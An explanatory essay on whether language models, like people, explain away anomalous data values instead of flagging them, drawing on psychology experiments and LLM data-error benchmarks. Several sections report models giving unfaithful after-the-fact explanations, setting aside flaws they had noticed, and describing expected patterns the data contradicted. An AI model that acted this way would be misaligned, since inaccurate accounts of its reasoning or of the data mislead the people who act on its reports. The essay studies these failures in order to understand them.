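# Do language models rationalise data anomalies the way humans do, and why that matters for explanations

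## What does it mean to rationalise an anomaly?

An anomaly is a data value or result that is unexpected given the rest of the data or background knowledge. It may be an error or a true but rare case. To rationalise an anomaly is to give a plausible reason why it makes sense, without evidence and without seriously considering that it may be an error. People sometimes do this, and so do large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. This matters more as models take over the reading of records, because people who act on a model's write-up may never look at the record itself.

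Suppose a loan application lists a monthly income of 48,000. Applicants with similar jobs earn about 4,800, and nothing else in the file bears on income. A lender asks a language model whether to approve the loan. The model might respond that the figure is ten times the usual one, may contain an extra zero typed by mistake, and should be checked against a payslip. This is flagging, which means stating explicitly that a value may be wrong or that the data do not support an answer. The model might instead calculate that the applicant can easily afford the repayments and recommend approval without commenting on the income. Or it might write that the high figure reflects a yearly bonus or an inheritance, and then recommend approval.

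Only the answer that mentions the bonus rationalises the anomaly. The silent approval may cost the lender just as much, but it gives no reason for the odd value. We can't tell from its text alone whether the model failed to notice that the value was odd or noticed and didn't mention it.

Researchers are already testing language models on this kind of work. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (Elfadel, 2025) compared them with a conventional machine-learning classifier on real loan-default data and assessed the models' explanations of their own verdicts. The models identified the main signs of financial risk but ranked their importance quite differently than the classifier did.

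### Kinds of anomaly

Foorthuis (2020), in *On the Nature and Types of Anomalies*, defines an anomaly as a case, or group of cases, that is unusual and does not fit the general patterns of most of the dataset. For loan records, it helps to widen this definition slightly to include missing values.

Mortgage records contain examples of most kinds of anomaly. US lenders file theirs each year with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency whose *2026 FIG (Filing Instructions Guide)* lists the automatic checks that lenders must run before filing. Some checks look for entry errors, such as an interest rate above 20 or between 0 and 0.5, which "may indicate a misplaced decimal point". Others look for missing data, such as the income that most applications to buy a home should state. A missing age appears in the file as the code 8888, which a program could easily read as a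 number. Other checks look for contradictions between fields. A borrower aged 45 and a reverse mortgage (a loan to an older owner against the value of the home) are each unremarkable, but together they trigger a check because such borrowers should generally be at least 62. Foorthuis gives the similar case of a ten-year-old who is 180 cm tall.

And some odd values are correct. A few people do earn 48,000 a month.

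An error can also occur after everyone has entered the right figure. *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language* (2026), which deals with industrial sensors, distinguishes real events in the plant from faulty instruments and from data corrupted on the way to the screen. Software that converts or scales a number incorrectly can change a reading even when the instrument works properly. Similarly, in the loan file, an applicant types 4800.0, a program drops the decimal point, and the lender sees 48000.

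The number is the same in all these cases, so it rarely shows which case applies. Foorthuis calls it "difficult at best" to tell genuine extremes from values that do not belong, since the true cause usually lies outside the data. Fixed limits do not help much either. The CFPB asks lenders to review any income of $10 million or more, so an income of 48,000 a month, or 576,000 a year, passes easily. It looks wrong only beside the incomes of similar applicants.

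### How a language model comes to write an explanation

A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. It writes by predicting a token, adding it to the text, and repeating. Developers usually train it further on human judgements of its answers, so that it produces more of what people rate highly.

When someone asks a model to explain an answer, it predicts new text, just as it did to produce the answer. Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that the model has no access to the computation behind its earlier answer, so its explanation cannot reflect that computation. That conclusion is probably too strong. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), researchers had some models predict the behaviour of others, with and without the others' explanations. The explanations improved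 the predictions in every case, and for the best models they corrected roughly a third of the wrong ones. So explanations carry some information about how a model decides.

Still, the model can produce a sentence about a bonus without any evidence of a bonus. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, argue that such text is persuasive because the model has learned from a vast range of human writing and human feedback has then trained it to produce coherent narratives. Models may also tend to give some answer rather than none. According to *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025), a confident story can be statistically likelier than an admission of ignorance, especially where the training text contains few such admissions. Developers can train against that tendency, so its strength has to be measured in each model.

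### Plausible, faithful and supported by evidence

People may call an explanation good because they find it coherent and convincing, or because it reports what drove the model's output. Agarwal and colleagues call the first kind plausible, meaning "coherent with human reasoning and understanding", and the second kind faithful, meaning that it "accurately represents the reasoning of the underlying model".

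Neither definition covers whether the explanation is true of the applicant, so we need a separate property. An explanation is evidentially supported if the data supplied warrant its claims about the world. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) develop this idea in *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces* for models that explain unusual days in data from people's phones. They want such systems to distinguish what is observed, what is inferred and what remains unknown. They call the failure to do so epistemic overreach, meaning that an explanation implies more than the available evidence can justify, even if nothing in it is known to be false. So even if the loan applicant turns out to have had a bonus, the model's explanation was still unsupported when the model wrote it.

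An explanation can be plausible without being faithful or supported. Suppose the model approves the loan and an engineer reruns the case with small changes. The model refuses the loan when the income is changed to 4,800, but changing the other fields makes no difference, so the income figure drove the approval. Now suppose the model had written that it approved the loan because the applicant works for a stable employer that pays yearly bonuses. Many readers would find that plausible. But the explanation is unfaithful, because the income figure decided the case, and unsupported, because the file contains no information about bonuses or the employer.

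If the model had instead written that it approved the loan because the applicant really earns 48,000 a month, the explanation would be faithful but unsupported. An experienced loan officer would hardly find it convincing, though a newcomer might. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) stress that persuasiveness depends on the reader, since technical language that persuades a layperson may seem flawed to a doctor. They also point out that a wrong answer can have a faithful explanation.

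Faithfulness is harder to establish than the engineer's rerun suggests, because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. Researchers therefore rely on proxies, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that these rest on different assumptions, so their results can vary across tasks and models.

The word "rationalisation" causes some confusion here because research on language models mostly uses it for something else. Herrewijnen and colleagues use it for a model's ability to justify its own decisions. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), which studies models that grade summaries, uses it for reasons given after the fact that do not reflect the real grounds of the verdict. The researchers altered labels attached to the material and found that the models' explanations frequently changed to match them. Both uses concern explanations of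 the model's own decision, whereas rationalising an anomaly means explaining a piece of data, which a model can do faithfully. If the assumption of a bonus really did lead the model to approve the loan, its explanation correctly reports the cause of the decision and still rationalises the anomaly.

### When an explanation is the right response

A lender who treated every high income as a typing mistake would offend some good customers. Whether to believe the 48,000 depends on how often errors produce such a figure and how often real incomes do. As an illustration, suppose 1% of records contain an entry error in the income field, 20% of those errors multiply an ordinary income by ten to give a figure like this one, and 1 applicant in 2,000 actually earns this much.

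The share of all records that show such an income because of a slip is 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.002. The share that show it correctly is 0.99 × 1/2,000 = 0.000495, where the 0.99 leaves out records that contain an error. The chance that the figure in front of the lender is an error is then

0.002 / (0.002 + 0.000495) ≈ 0.80.

Out of 200,000 applications, 400 contain a tenfold slip and 99 come from people who really earn 48,000 a month. The lender sees 499 files that look alike, and 400 of them are wrong. If anything, this overstates the chance that the figure is correct, because it ignores other mistakes. For example, an applicant who earns 4,000 a month but enters a year's pay in the monthly box also reports 48,000.

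The 80% probability of an extra zero doesn't change when the model suggests a bonus, because the 99 genuine cases already include everyone whose income is high because of a bonus, along with the heirs and the surgeons. If 30 of the 99 had a bonus, the bonus story is true in 30 of the 499 files, or about 6%. The story seems to help because a bonus would explain the 48,000, but an extra zero would explain it equally well, so which is more likely depends on how common each is. Adding detail to the story only makes it fit fewer of the 99 cases.

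Evidence can change the chance that a recorded income is an error. Suppose a matching payslip exists for 90% of the genuine high earners and, through some further mix-up, for 1% of the errors. Among applicants with such a payslip, about 89 are genuine and 4 are errors, so the chance of error drops to about 4%. It is then sensible to accept the income and explain it.

The chance of error also depends on the population. At a private bank where 1 applicant in 200 earns this much, the same error rates give about a 29% chance that the figure is wrong. An error and a real income are equally likely when roughly 1 applicant in 500 earns this much. Real rates are hard to find, though people whose work involves surprising numbers tend to suspect error first. In *When Not to Trust a Published A/B Test*, an experimenter who worked at Microsoft and Airbnb recalls that "probably 9 out of 10 times" an extreme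 result turned out to have an invalidating fault. That number is one person's recollection of experiments comparing two versions of a product, so it cannot be applied to loan files.

Good evidence for an explanation sometimes lies outside the data. The World Bank's *Motivation*, a chapter on using language models to explain odd values in development statistics, gives the example of a country's GDP falling 15% in one year. A war or a pandemic could explain the fall, and a model may have learned of it in training. Anyone can check whether the event took place. A model has no comparable knowledge of one applicant's bonus. Even for GDP, the World Bank's system leaves other possibilities open by making the model choose from a fixed list of labels, which includes an outside cause, a change in how the statistic is measured, a data error and insufficient data.

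The list guards against leaving out the most likely explanation. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, 2026), a survey of how language models infer explanations, separates generating candidate explanations from selecting the best one. If the candidates for the 48,000 are a bonus, an inheritance and a second job, choosing the best of them still produces a rationalisation, because the most likely explanation is not among them.

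An 80% chance of error also doesn't justify changing the figure to 4,800 without asking, because one in five of the suspicious files is correct. When a quality check flags a value, the CFPB's *2021 Edit Specifications* sensibly require the lender to confirm that it is accurate or correct it before filing. A genuine high earner whose file is flagged then has to provide a payslip and perhaps wait an extra day.

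### What would show that a model rationalises

A model rationalises an anomaly in the full sense only if it can detect the fault, does not flag it, and offers a reason that the evidence does not support. An unsupported reason in the model's answer is therefore not enough on its own to show rationalisation.

A model can rationalise an anomaly only if it can recognise it, so the first question is whether the model can recognise 48,000 as unusual. One test is to give the same model the same record in a separate session and ask whether anything looks wrong. A single try is weak evidence either way, because a model's answers vary from run to run. A correct answer shows only that the model can detect the fault, not that it did so while assessing the loan. Any reasoning the model wrote out before giving its assessment may help show whether it did, if that reasoning mentions the figure.

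A response counts as rationalising only if it doesn't flag the anomaly, because a model may properly mention a bonus as one possibility. If it writes that the income could reflect a bonus or a typing mistake, and that the lender should check, it has left open the possibility of error and has not rationalised anything. The response must also give an unsupported reason, because a model that neither flags the anomaly nor explains it has only stayed silent. A second file, identical except for a payslip that documents the bonus, is a useful comparison. If the model flags this file just as readily, it may be flagging every large number, and the lender learns little from its flag on the first file.

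*Tampered ML* (2026) comes close to a case that meets all the conditions, although it concerns flawed research plans rather than odd data values. Models chose between machine-learning research proposals, one of which the researchers had tampered with, and they often picked the tampered one. Their written reasoning frequently identified the relevant methodological problem, then dismissed it as standard practice or took the proposal's own justification as evidence. In those cases, the models could spot the fault but set it aside for a reason that did not remove it. Some of those reasons came from the proposal, however, whereas the applicant's bonus would be the model's own invention. Other wrong choices came from other sources, such as the model's memory of the original paper, and are not rationalisations.

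## How do people treat data that do not fit?

Psychologists have studied this question since the 1940s. People in their experiments have missed anomalies, stayed silent about them, explained them away and queried them, as a lender might with the income of 48,000. Few of the experiments were designed to separate these responses, so it takes some care to tell which experiments are about rationalising.

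### Playing cards in the wrong colour

In *On the Perception of Incongruity*, Bruner and Postman (1949) showed playing cards to 28 students at Harvard and Radcliffe. Some cards had the wrong colour, such as a black three of hearts or a red six of spades. They used a tachistoscope, a device that displays a picture for a fraction of a second, to show each card for 10 milliseconds at first and then for longer and longer, up to one second. After each exposure, the students reported everything they saw or thought they saw.

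On average they needed 28 milliseconds to identify a normal card and 114 milliseconds, about four times as long, to identify a trick card. They had identified every normal card by 350 milliseconds, but still could not identify about one trick card in ten after a full second.

Twenty-seven of the 28 students reported a trick card as an ordinary card at least once before they got one right. A student shown the red six of spades might confidently report a normal six of spades or a six of hearts. One student called the black three of hearts the three of spades 44 times. Half the students reported in-between colours for red trick cards, such as purple or "rusty black". Sixteen became confused at some point, and one of them was no longer sure what a spade looked like. Recognition sometimes came suddenly: "Good Lord, what have I been saying? That's a red six of spades."

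Most of these students were not rationalising, because a student who saw an ordinary six of spades had nothing to explain. The closest case was a student who described the red six of clubs as a six of clubs "illuminated by red light". This student had seen the red and supplied a cause for it, although the device lit the cards with ordinary daylight tubes.

Bruner and Postman concluded that people resist seeing the unexpected, but a simpler explanation may be that people take longer to recognise unfamiliar things, such as red spades. Students needed 360 milliseconds to recognise a trick card when it was the first card they saw, but only 84 once they had seen two or three other trick cards. Horner and Tung repeated the experiment in 2011 and described their findings as "inconsistent with an interpretation of resistance to incongruities". FORRT's *On the Perception of Incongruity*, an entry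 in an online atlas of replication studies, records the outcome as mixed.

### Seven responses to a surprising result

People who have time to study a result can see that it doesn't fit their theory and still not change their minds. In *Psychological Responses to Anomalous Data*, Chinn and Brewer (1992) proposed seven basic ways people respond to information that contradicts a theory they hold. The history of science has familiar examples of each.

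| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Ignoring the result | A physicist leaves a report of a perpetual-motion machine unread. |
| Rejecting it as wrong | Some critics of Galileo blamed his telescope for the moons he saw around Jupiter. |
| Excluding it from what the theory should explain | Some scientists took the constant jiggling of tiny particles in water to be a matter for biology, not physics. |
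| Holding it in abeyance | Astronomers lived for decades with a small unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit. |
| Reinterpreting it to fit | Geologists who blamed volcanoes for the death of the dinosaurs attributed the iridium in rocks of that age to eruptions, not to an asteroid. |
| Changing the theory at its edges | The astronomer Le Verrier kept Newton's law of gravity and proposed an unseen planet to explain Mercury's drift. |
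| Changing the theory itself | Einstein replaced Newton's law with general relativity, which accounts for the drift. |

The first six responses leave the main theory in place, which is not always a mistake. Le Verrier had already explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by proposing an unseen planet, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune close to where he said it would be. The planet he proposed near Mercury was never found. Both proposals were reasonable when he made them, because astronomers could test them by looking where he told them to.

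The list also shows that people can explain a result away by calling it an error. A scientist who rejects an unwelcome measurement may be protecting a theory. A lender who queries the 48,000 also suspects the data, but intends to check it. The lender who invents a bonus is doing something closer to reinterpretation, which preserves the belief that the file is correct. To tell whether someone is rationalising, we therefore need to know what they already believe and whether they are willing to question it.

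### How a hypothesis can hide a gorilla

A hypothesis can also stop people from looking at the data closely enough to notice an anomaly. In *A hypothesis is a liability*, Yanai and Lercher (2020) gave students an invented dataset containing the body mass index (weight relative to height) and daily step count of 1,786 people. Plotting one against the other reveals a picture of a gorilla waving.

One group of students had to test three hypotheses, such as that women who take more steps have a lower body mass index, and say whether they could conclude anything else. The other group only had to say what they concluded from the data. Students could test the hypotheses without drawing the plot, and those who were given hypotheses very often skipped it. Only 5 of the 19 students with hypotheses found the gorilla, compared with 9 of the 14 without.

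Yanai and Lercher describe the students without a hypothesis as almost five times more likely to find the gorilla, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Those students were about two and a half times as likely to find it (64% compared with 26%). The groups were also small, and the results give modest support to the plausible idea that having a hypothesis makes people more likely to miss the gorilla. A reanalysis in Bayesian Spectacles' *Redefine Statistical Significance XIX* found the results about six times more likely if that idea is true than if hypotheses make no difference.

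The students who missed the gorilla never saw it, so they had nothing to explain away. A second experiment tested how people interpret a pattern they do see. In *Novel predictions arise from contradictions*, Yanai and Lercher (2021) asked 171 computer science students whether they expected wealth and happiness to rise together, then showed them an invented plot with two conflicting trends. Richer people were happier within each age group but less happy across the whole plot.

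When asked whether the data suggested that wealth leads to happiness, 42 (35%) of the 119 students who had expected a positive link answered yes, compared with 7 (13%) of the 52 who had expected a negative one. Some students may have answered from what they believed about money without studying the plot. But about two-thirds of those who had expected a positive link answered no.

### Data scientists and the 38-year-olds

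Students in a short exercise may not be looking for faults, and professionals who build predictive models should be better placed to find them. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 people who worked on machine learning at a large technology company examine a model trained on 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

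Each participant used an interpretability tool, software that charts how much each input, such as age or education, contributes to a model's predictions. Six used a generalised additive model (GAM), which is simple enough that users can plot the effect of one input at a time. The other five used SHAP, which takes a more complex model and divides the credit for each prediction among the inputs.

The researchers had interviewed six other data scientists about problems they commonly met at work, and they built these problems into the task. For example, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age in the dataset, to imitate a common way of filling in missing values. As a result, the model's predictions spiked at 38. Earnings do not really jump at 38 and drop again a year later, so the spike was a sign of a fault in the data.

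| Problem | How it appeared | Participants who identified it (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | The age 38 for a tenth of the high earners | 4 |
| Duplicate categories | "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" as separate types of work | 1 |
| Redundant inputs | Education listed twice, in words and as a number | 3 |
| Arbitrary categories | Weekly working hours grouped as 0–30, 30–60, 60–90 and over 90 | 3 |
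| Outdated data | A question about whether the 1994 model would work today | 10 |
| Too little evidence | A request to improve the model on the basis of 20 wrong predictions | 8 |

The researchers asked a question about each problem and scored the answers generously, giving credit for any mention of confusion, suspicion or a need for more testing. Even so, participants earned credit in 11 of 44 attempts on the four problems that lay in the data themselves. They did far better on the last two problems, where the question pointed more or less directly at the difficulty. They were also fairly confident, rating their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average.

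One participant said that age 38 seemed to have the strongest positive influence on income and added, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran a separate statistical test on age, found that the result matched the SHAP chart, and said that all was good, with the highest possible confidence. But the test used the same altered ages, so its result was almost certain to match the chart.

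Kaur and colleagues describe participants like these as using the tools to rationalise suspicious observations. This is a looser sense of "rationalise" than inventing a bonus as an explanation, because neither participant proposed a reason why 38-year-olds should earn so much. Both accepted the pattern because a chart showed it, though the first admitted being puzzled.

Some people did invent reasons in a larger survey, where the same researchers showed charts from the same models to 197 people with machine-learning experience. For about half of them, the researchers had rearranged the names of the inputs so that the least important appeared to be the most important. One participant who saw these scrambled charts concluded that a college education, a full-time job, marriage and white race indicated a high income, "which makes actual sense". Another, who saw the correct charts, approved of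 the model linking widowhood to higher earnings because widowed people are more likely to inherit. The data contained no information about inheritances, and an inheritance is not earnings. This is the same kind of reasoning as in the loan example.

The survey also suggests that some participants had doubts they did not voice. Those who saw the scrambled charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, so the scrambling had registered with at least some of them. Yet few mentioned any suspicion in their written answers, and they rated the model about as ready for use as the other participants did. Overall, about two-thirds of participants gave it a favourable rating.

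Some participants did flag the fault. One asked, "What the heck is happening with the 37/38 year olds?" Another, with only two months' experience of machine learning, worried that the spike in the late thirties described a very specific group of people. A participant with four years' experience saw no red flags, but in general people with more experience were more reluctant to deploy the model.

The study shows that trained people sometimes invent reasons for patterns in data, but not how often, because the researchers did not count such reasons separately. The low detection rates also do not distinguish people who never noticed a fault from people who noticed it and let it pass.

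### Settling for a good-enough answer

In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) later tested whether bounded rationality could explain why people misread these tools. Bounded rationality is the idea that people have limited time, information and attention, so they usually stop at an answer that seems good enough instead of searching for the best one. If so, a clear chart might make misreading more likely by offering such an answer straight away.

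In the experiment, 119 practitioners answered five multiple-choice questions about the same census data, again with the false 38s. Twenty-five had no interpretability tool, and the rest used one of four tools. Those without a tool got 59% of the answers right and took about 20 minutes. The groups with tools got between 41% and 44% right and took 3 to 5 minutes. People without a tool took longer partly because they had to write code or read documentation to get comparable charts.

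Kaur and colleagues wrote some of the answer options to sound plausible. People with tools chose these 60% of the time, compared with 39% for people without tools, which the researchers see as evidence that the tools led people to settle for plausible answers. But three of the five options for each question were plausible, and two of the five counted as correct. Random guessing would produce a plausible answer 60% of the time and a correct one 40% of the time, which almost exactly matches the tool users' results. They may have found the plausible answers convincing, or they may have glanced at the chart and guessed. The experiment is stronger evidence that the tools reduced effort and accuracy than that plausibility was the reason.

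Adding interactive features meant to make people think harder did not improve accuracy. The people who did best tended to be less confident in their answers and more inclined to believe the data contained errors, though these links were weak.

People who doubt what they see can also misidentify the fault. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) observed 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists using SHAP to study Titanic passenger records. Novices readily built stories around the charts. One supposed that richer passengers survived more often because they were in safer surroundings with more boats. The experts were more sceptical, but when the charts revealed odd data points, several blamed SHAP instead of the data or the model. Only two experts correctly separated the tool from the fault it had revealed. The novices scored slightly higher on questions about the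 charts (81% against 74%), perhaps because they read them more closely.

### Reasons for one's own choices

When people explain their own behaviour, as when they explain patterns in data, they can give plausible reasons that have little to do with the real cause. The classic evidence comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). In one study, the researchers asked shoppers which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position when explaining their choice, and virtually all denied that it could have had an effect when asked.

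Nisbett and Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind such judgements, and instead consult their general beliefs about what could plausibly influence someone. This would explain their finding that outsiders who only heard a description of a situation often gave the same reasons as the people who had been in it.

Smith and Miller (1978) objected in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes* that this test was unfair. Researchers discovered many of the effects by comparing groups of people, but each participant experienced only one condition. Likewise, no shopper could have known that other shoppers favoured the right-hand pair. A person may be unaware of such a statistical effect and still have good insight into other decisions, especially slow and deliberate ones.

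The objection narrows the conclusion, but the problem remains, because the shoppers gave reasons when they could have said they did not know why they preferred one pair. People do something similar in choice blindness experiments, where they defend choices they never made.

### Can rationalising be useful?

The psychologist Fiery Cushman argues in *Rationalization Is Rational* (2020) that people's habit of making up reasons has some benefit. He discusses people who act first, then invent the beliefs and desires that would have made the action sensible, and often adopt them.

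Cushman starts from the fact that much behaviour comes from habit, instinct or social custom rather than deliberate reasoning. These influences can carry useful information that the person has never put into words. Suppose someone always avoids a certain road out of habit and, when asked why, decides that it must be dangerous. The person did not avoid the road because of this belief. But if the habit began because older relatives knew of accidents there, the belief is true, and the person can now use it to plan other journeys or warn a visitor. Cushman calls such an explanation a useful fiction because it describes reasoning that never happened but makes hidden information available for later reasoning.

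Critics replied to Cushman in the same journal. Ellis and Schwitzgebel argued that people more often rationalise to defend a conclusion they already favour than in the way Cushman described, and that this can entrench mistakes. Quilty-Dunn argued that much rationalising protects people's self-image from evidence that they are incompetent or immoral, which helps them stay motivated but does not make their beliefs truer.

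Even if Cushman is right about behaviour, his argument carries over poorly to data, because it depends on the action having a source that contains useful information. A typing error contains no information about why an applicant is rich. If the 48,000 has an extra zero, explaining it as a bonus gives the lender a false belief as well as a wrong number. The explanation can still help if the lender treats it as a guess, because it suggests a document to ask for.

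### When people suspect the method first

Some people routinely treat surprises as possible errors. In the 1990s the psychologist Kevin Dunbar spent a year observing leading molecular biology laboratories. He recorded the meetings at which scientists presented new results to colleagues, so he could follow their reasoning as it happened rather than rely on their later recollections. He described that reasoning in *How Scientists Think* (1997) and related papers.

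More than half of the results were unexpected. The scientists usually first suspected a problem with the method, such as a contaminated sample or the wrong conditions for a reaction. They then repeated the experiment or changed the procedure. If the surprising result kept coming back, they started to look for a new explanation, often with the help of colleagues who challenged their first interpretation.

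This is very different from the response to the 38-year-olds, and the two groups' circumstances may explain why. The biologists had produced the data themselves, so they knew many ways an experiment could go wrong, and they could run it again. The data scientists received a finished dataset and polished charts, and they couldn't ask the people recorded as 38 for their real ages. A loan officer is somewhere in between, because they can't observe an applicant's earnings but can ask for a payslip.

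Yanai and Lercher point out that scientists look for problems with their method when a result contradicts their prediction, but tend to stop looking once the expected pattern appears. Errors that produce expected results then go unnoticed. For example, if an applicant earns 480 a month but a typing error turns it into 4,800, and 4,800 is normal for the job, even a careful lender is unlikely to ask about it.

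## Do models notice a fault that nobody has pointed out?

A lender can ask a model which values in a loan file look wrong, or only whether to approve the loan. If the file lists an income of 48,000, the model has to compare that figure with something to judge whether it looks wrong. But it can recommend approval by taking the figure as given, without raising the possibility of an error.

A model that finds errors when asked may therefore still fail to mention them during other work. Asking it to look for errors implies that there may be some, and the natural reply is a list of suspicious values, whereas a question about approval mostly leads to a recommendation. The data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study also did much better when a question directed them to the problem.

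### Finding errors on request

Language models have had some of this ability for years. In 2023 researchers showed that GPT-4 could point out surprising patterns in generalised additive models, the simple models that some of those data scientists examined. In 2024 other researchers found that language models could detect some anomalies in measurements taken over time, though specialised software did better.

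More recent models can find most errors in a small, simple table. *Can LLMs Serve as a Data Error Detection Engine?* (Plazotta and Klettke, 2026) tested ten models on 48 datasets, telling them each time to identify the values that did not belong. The easier datasets were lists of colours, car brands or capital cities with stray words such as "tree" mixed in. The harder ones were tables of invented customers, where a phone prefix might belong to the wrong country or an age might not match the date of birth.

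The six proprietary models, which included Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, found on average 90% of the errors in customer tables with 1,000 values and 81% in tables with 20,000. Most of the missed errors were streets listed in the wrong city, which a model can catch only if it knows where the street is. These scores measure recall, the share of real errors that a model finds, so they don't count false alarms. Plazotta and Klettke did see some false alarms, including reports of words that were not in the data.

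*TABARD* (Roy Choudhury, Iyengar and colleagues, 2025) also measured false alarms and covered a wider range of faults. It used GPT-4o to plant eight types of fault in more than 5,000 tables. The faults included a negative quantity, an order date after the shipping date, a total that does not add up, a sale in the year 1600, a customer in Atlantis, inconsistent formats, exposed card details and badly structured tables.

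The researchers first told the models only that a table might contain problems. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both released in 2024, found between 43% and 59% of the faulty cells, depending on the set of tables. Only 29% to 50% of the cells they flagged were faulty. Naming the type of fault and giving an example usually reduced false alarms, but neither model found more faults, so the vague request alone does not explain why they missed some.

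The type of fault mattered more. With one of the more elaborate prompts, GPT-4o found 78% of the invalid values in one set of short tables, 44% of the factual errors and 27% of the inconsistencies. An income with an extra zero is still a valid number, so it may be harder to find than a negative quantity. The higher scores in Plazotta and Klettke's study could reflect newer models, easier faults or both.

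A model can also score well on recall by flagging almost everything. *SmartBench* (Zou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested how models judged records from homes full of connected devices, using a mixture of real and generated data. Half of the records contained a fault. Some records were snapshots of 62 devices, in which a fault might be a heater and an air conditioner running together. Others were logs of events, in which a fault might be a humidifier running while the humidity kept falling.

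| Model | Faulty snapshots caught | Normal snapshots flagged | Faulty logs caught | Normal logs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 69% | 6% | 49% | 22% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85% | 30% | 80% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86% | 47% | 91% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74% | 42% | 59% | 40% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most faulty logs, but it also flagged 78% of the normal ones, so a flag from it is weak evidence of a fault. False alarms would be a bigger problem in real homes, where faults are rarer. Suppose 10 homes in 1,000 have a fault. At the snapshot rates in the table, GPT-5 would flag about 7 of them along with 54 normal homes, while Gemini 3 Pro would flag 8 or 9 along with 294 normal homes.

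Zou and colleagues also checked whether the models had found the right fault by scoring the overlap between the devices a model named and the devices that caused it. A model that names the one faulty device and one other scores 0.5. The best average was 0.49 for snapshots and 0.37 for logs.

They then compared the models' explanations of 200 faults with explanations written by people. GPT-5-mini rated the match from 1 to 5, and a rating of 4 or more counted as acceptable. Gemini 3 Pro did best on snapshots, where 74% of its explanations were acceptable. On logs, no model's average rating was above 3.19. The ratings are somewhat uncertain because GPT-5-mini was also one of the models tested.

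These mistaken explanations are not rationalisations, because the model had already flagged a problem. But they can still mislead. A lender who reads that the 48,000 is suspicious because the applicant's job title looks false will check the wrong document.

### Meeting an error during other work

In *RADAR*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) planted faults in the data behind ordinary questions. One question asks for the average taxi fare per mile, and the table might contain a short ride that cost $10,000 or a ride recorded as ending before it began. Each fault changes the result, so a model must deal with it to answer correctly. Data scientists wrote the faults for 53 such questions.

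The models did far worse on the faulty tables than on clean ones, even when they could write and run code. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with code.

| Model | Clean table | Missing values | Placeholders such as 9999 | Extreme values | Mixed formats | Contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 98 | 38 | 42 | 60 | 74 | 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85 | 74 | 55 | 65 | 74 | 45 |
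| o4-mini | 100 | 51 | 55 | 83 | 79 | 41 |

All three models did worst on contradictions between columns. o4-mini answered every question correctly on clean tables but fewer than half when the tables contained contradictions. It did better with extreme values, the type of fault most like the 48,000.

Gu and colleagues also told the models to pay attention to all five types of fault, without saying whether a particular table contained any. A user who asks for an average gives no such warning, so models might do worse in everyday use.

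Gu and colleagues marked only the final answer, so their scores do not measure how often the models noticed a fault. A program that deletes every incomplete row can produce the right average without the model identifying the problem, and the researchers found that models using code sometimes did this. A model might also recognise a fault but repair it wrongly. o4-mini got 68% right where the proper repair was to delete rows, but 45% where it had to work out the correct value from other cells. The scores also do not show whether a model that gave a wrong average stayed silent about the strange ride or invented a reason for it.

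*When plotting, LLMs see what they expect to see* (Couch and Altman, 2025) includes some of the models' responses. Couch and Altman, who work at the data analysis software company Posit, secretly altered well-known datasets before asking models to plot and describe them. In a dataset about cars, they reversed the horsepower figures so that more powerful cars appeared to use less fuel. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each drew the chart and then reported the usual pattern, in which more powerful cars use more fuel.

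None of the published extracts mentions the reversed trend, so none gives a reason for it. The models described a normal chart, much as Bruner and Postman's students reported a normal card when shown a red six of spades.

Poor chart reading is unlikely to be the cause. Altman and Couch's follow-up, *LLMs interpret plots well, until expectations interfere* (2026), used charts with neutral labels such as x and y. GPT-5.2 described all of them correctly, Claude Opus 4.5 92% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85%. Yet none of these models ever reported the reversed trend in a dataset where larger diamonds cost less.

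Altman and Couch then had a second copy of each model describe the chart without telling it what the data were about. These descriptions were fairly accurate, but the main model usually expressed doubt about them or ignored them, and reported the pattern that its prior knowledge suggested.

The models did better with unfamiliar data, though they still missed many of the surprises. In one invented dataset, students who studied for 20 to 25 hours a week had much higher exam scores than those who studied less or more. Couch and Altman said that such a chart would make them ask whether the data were faulty or whether those students had joined a special programme. All three models mentioned the cluster, but in the quoted replies none of them suggested that the data might be faulty. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to explaining the cluster, but its remark that "there might be other factors at play"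 is too vague to count as a reason.

When Altman and Couch told models to describe only the visual pattern before interpreting it, accuracy on data of this kind rose to 92%. The same instruction made no difference with the famous datasets, perhaps because the models had stronger expectations about them.

### The gorilla again

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both missed the gorilla in the invented step-count data, as many students had. *Your AI can't see gorillas*, a blog post from February 2025, describes giving the models the data with an open-ended request to examine it and draw conclusions. The post reproduces the replies in full, so we can see what each model did instead of flagging the pattern.

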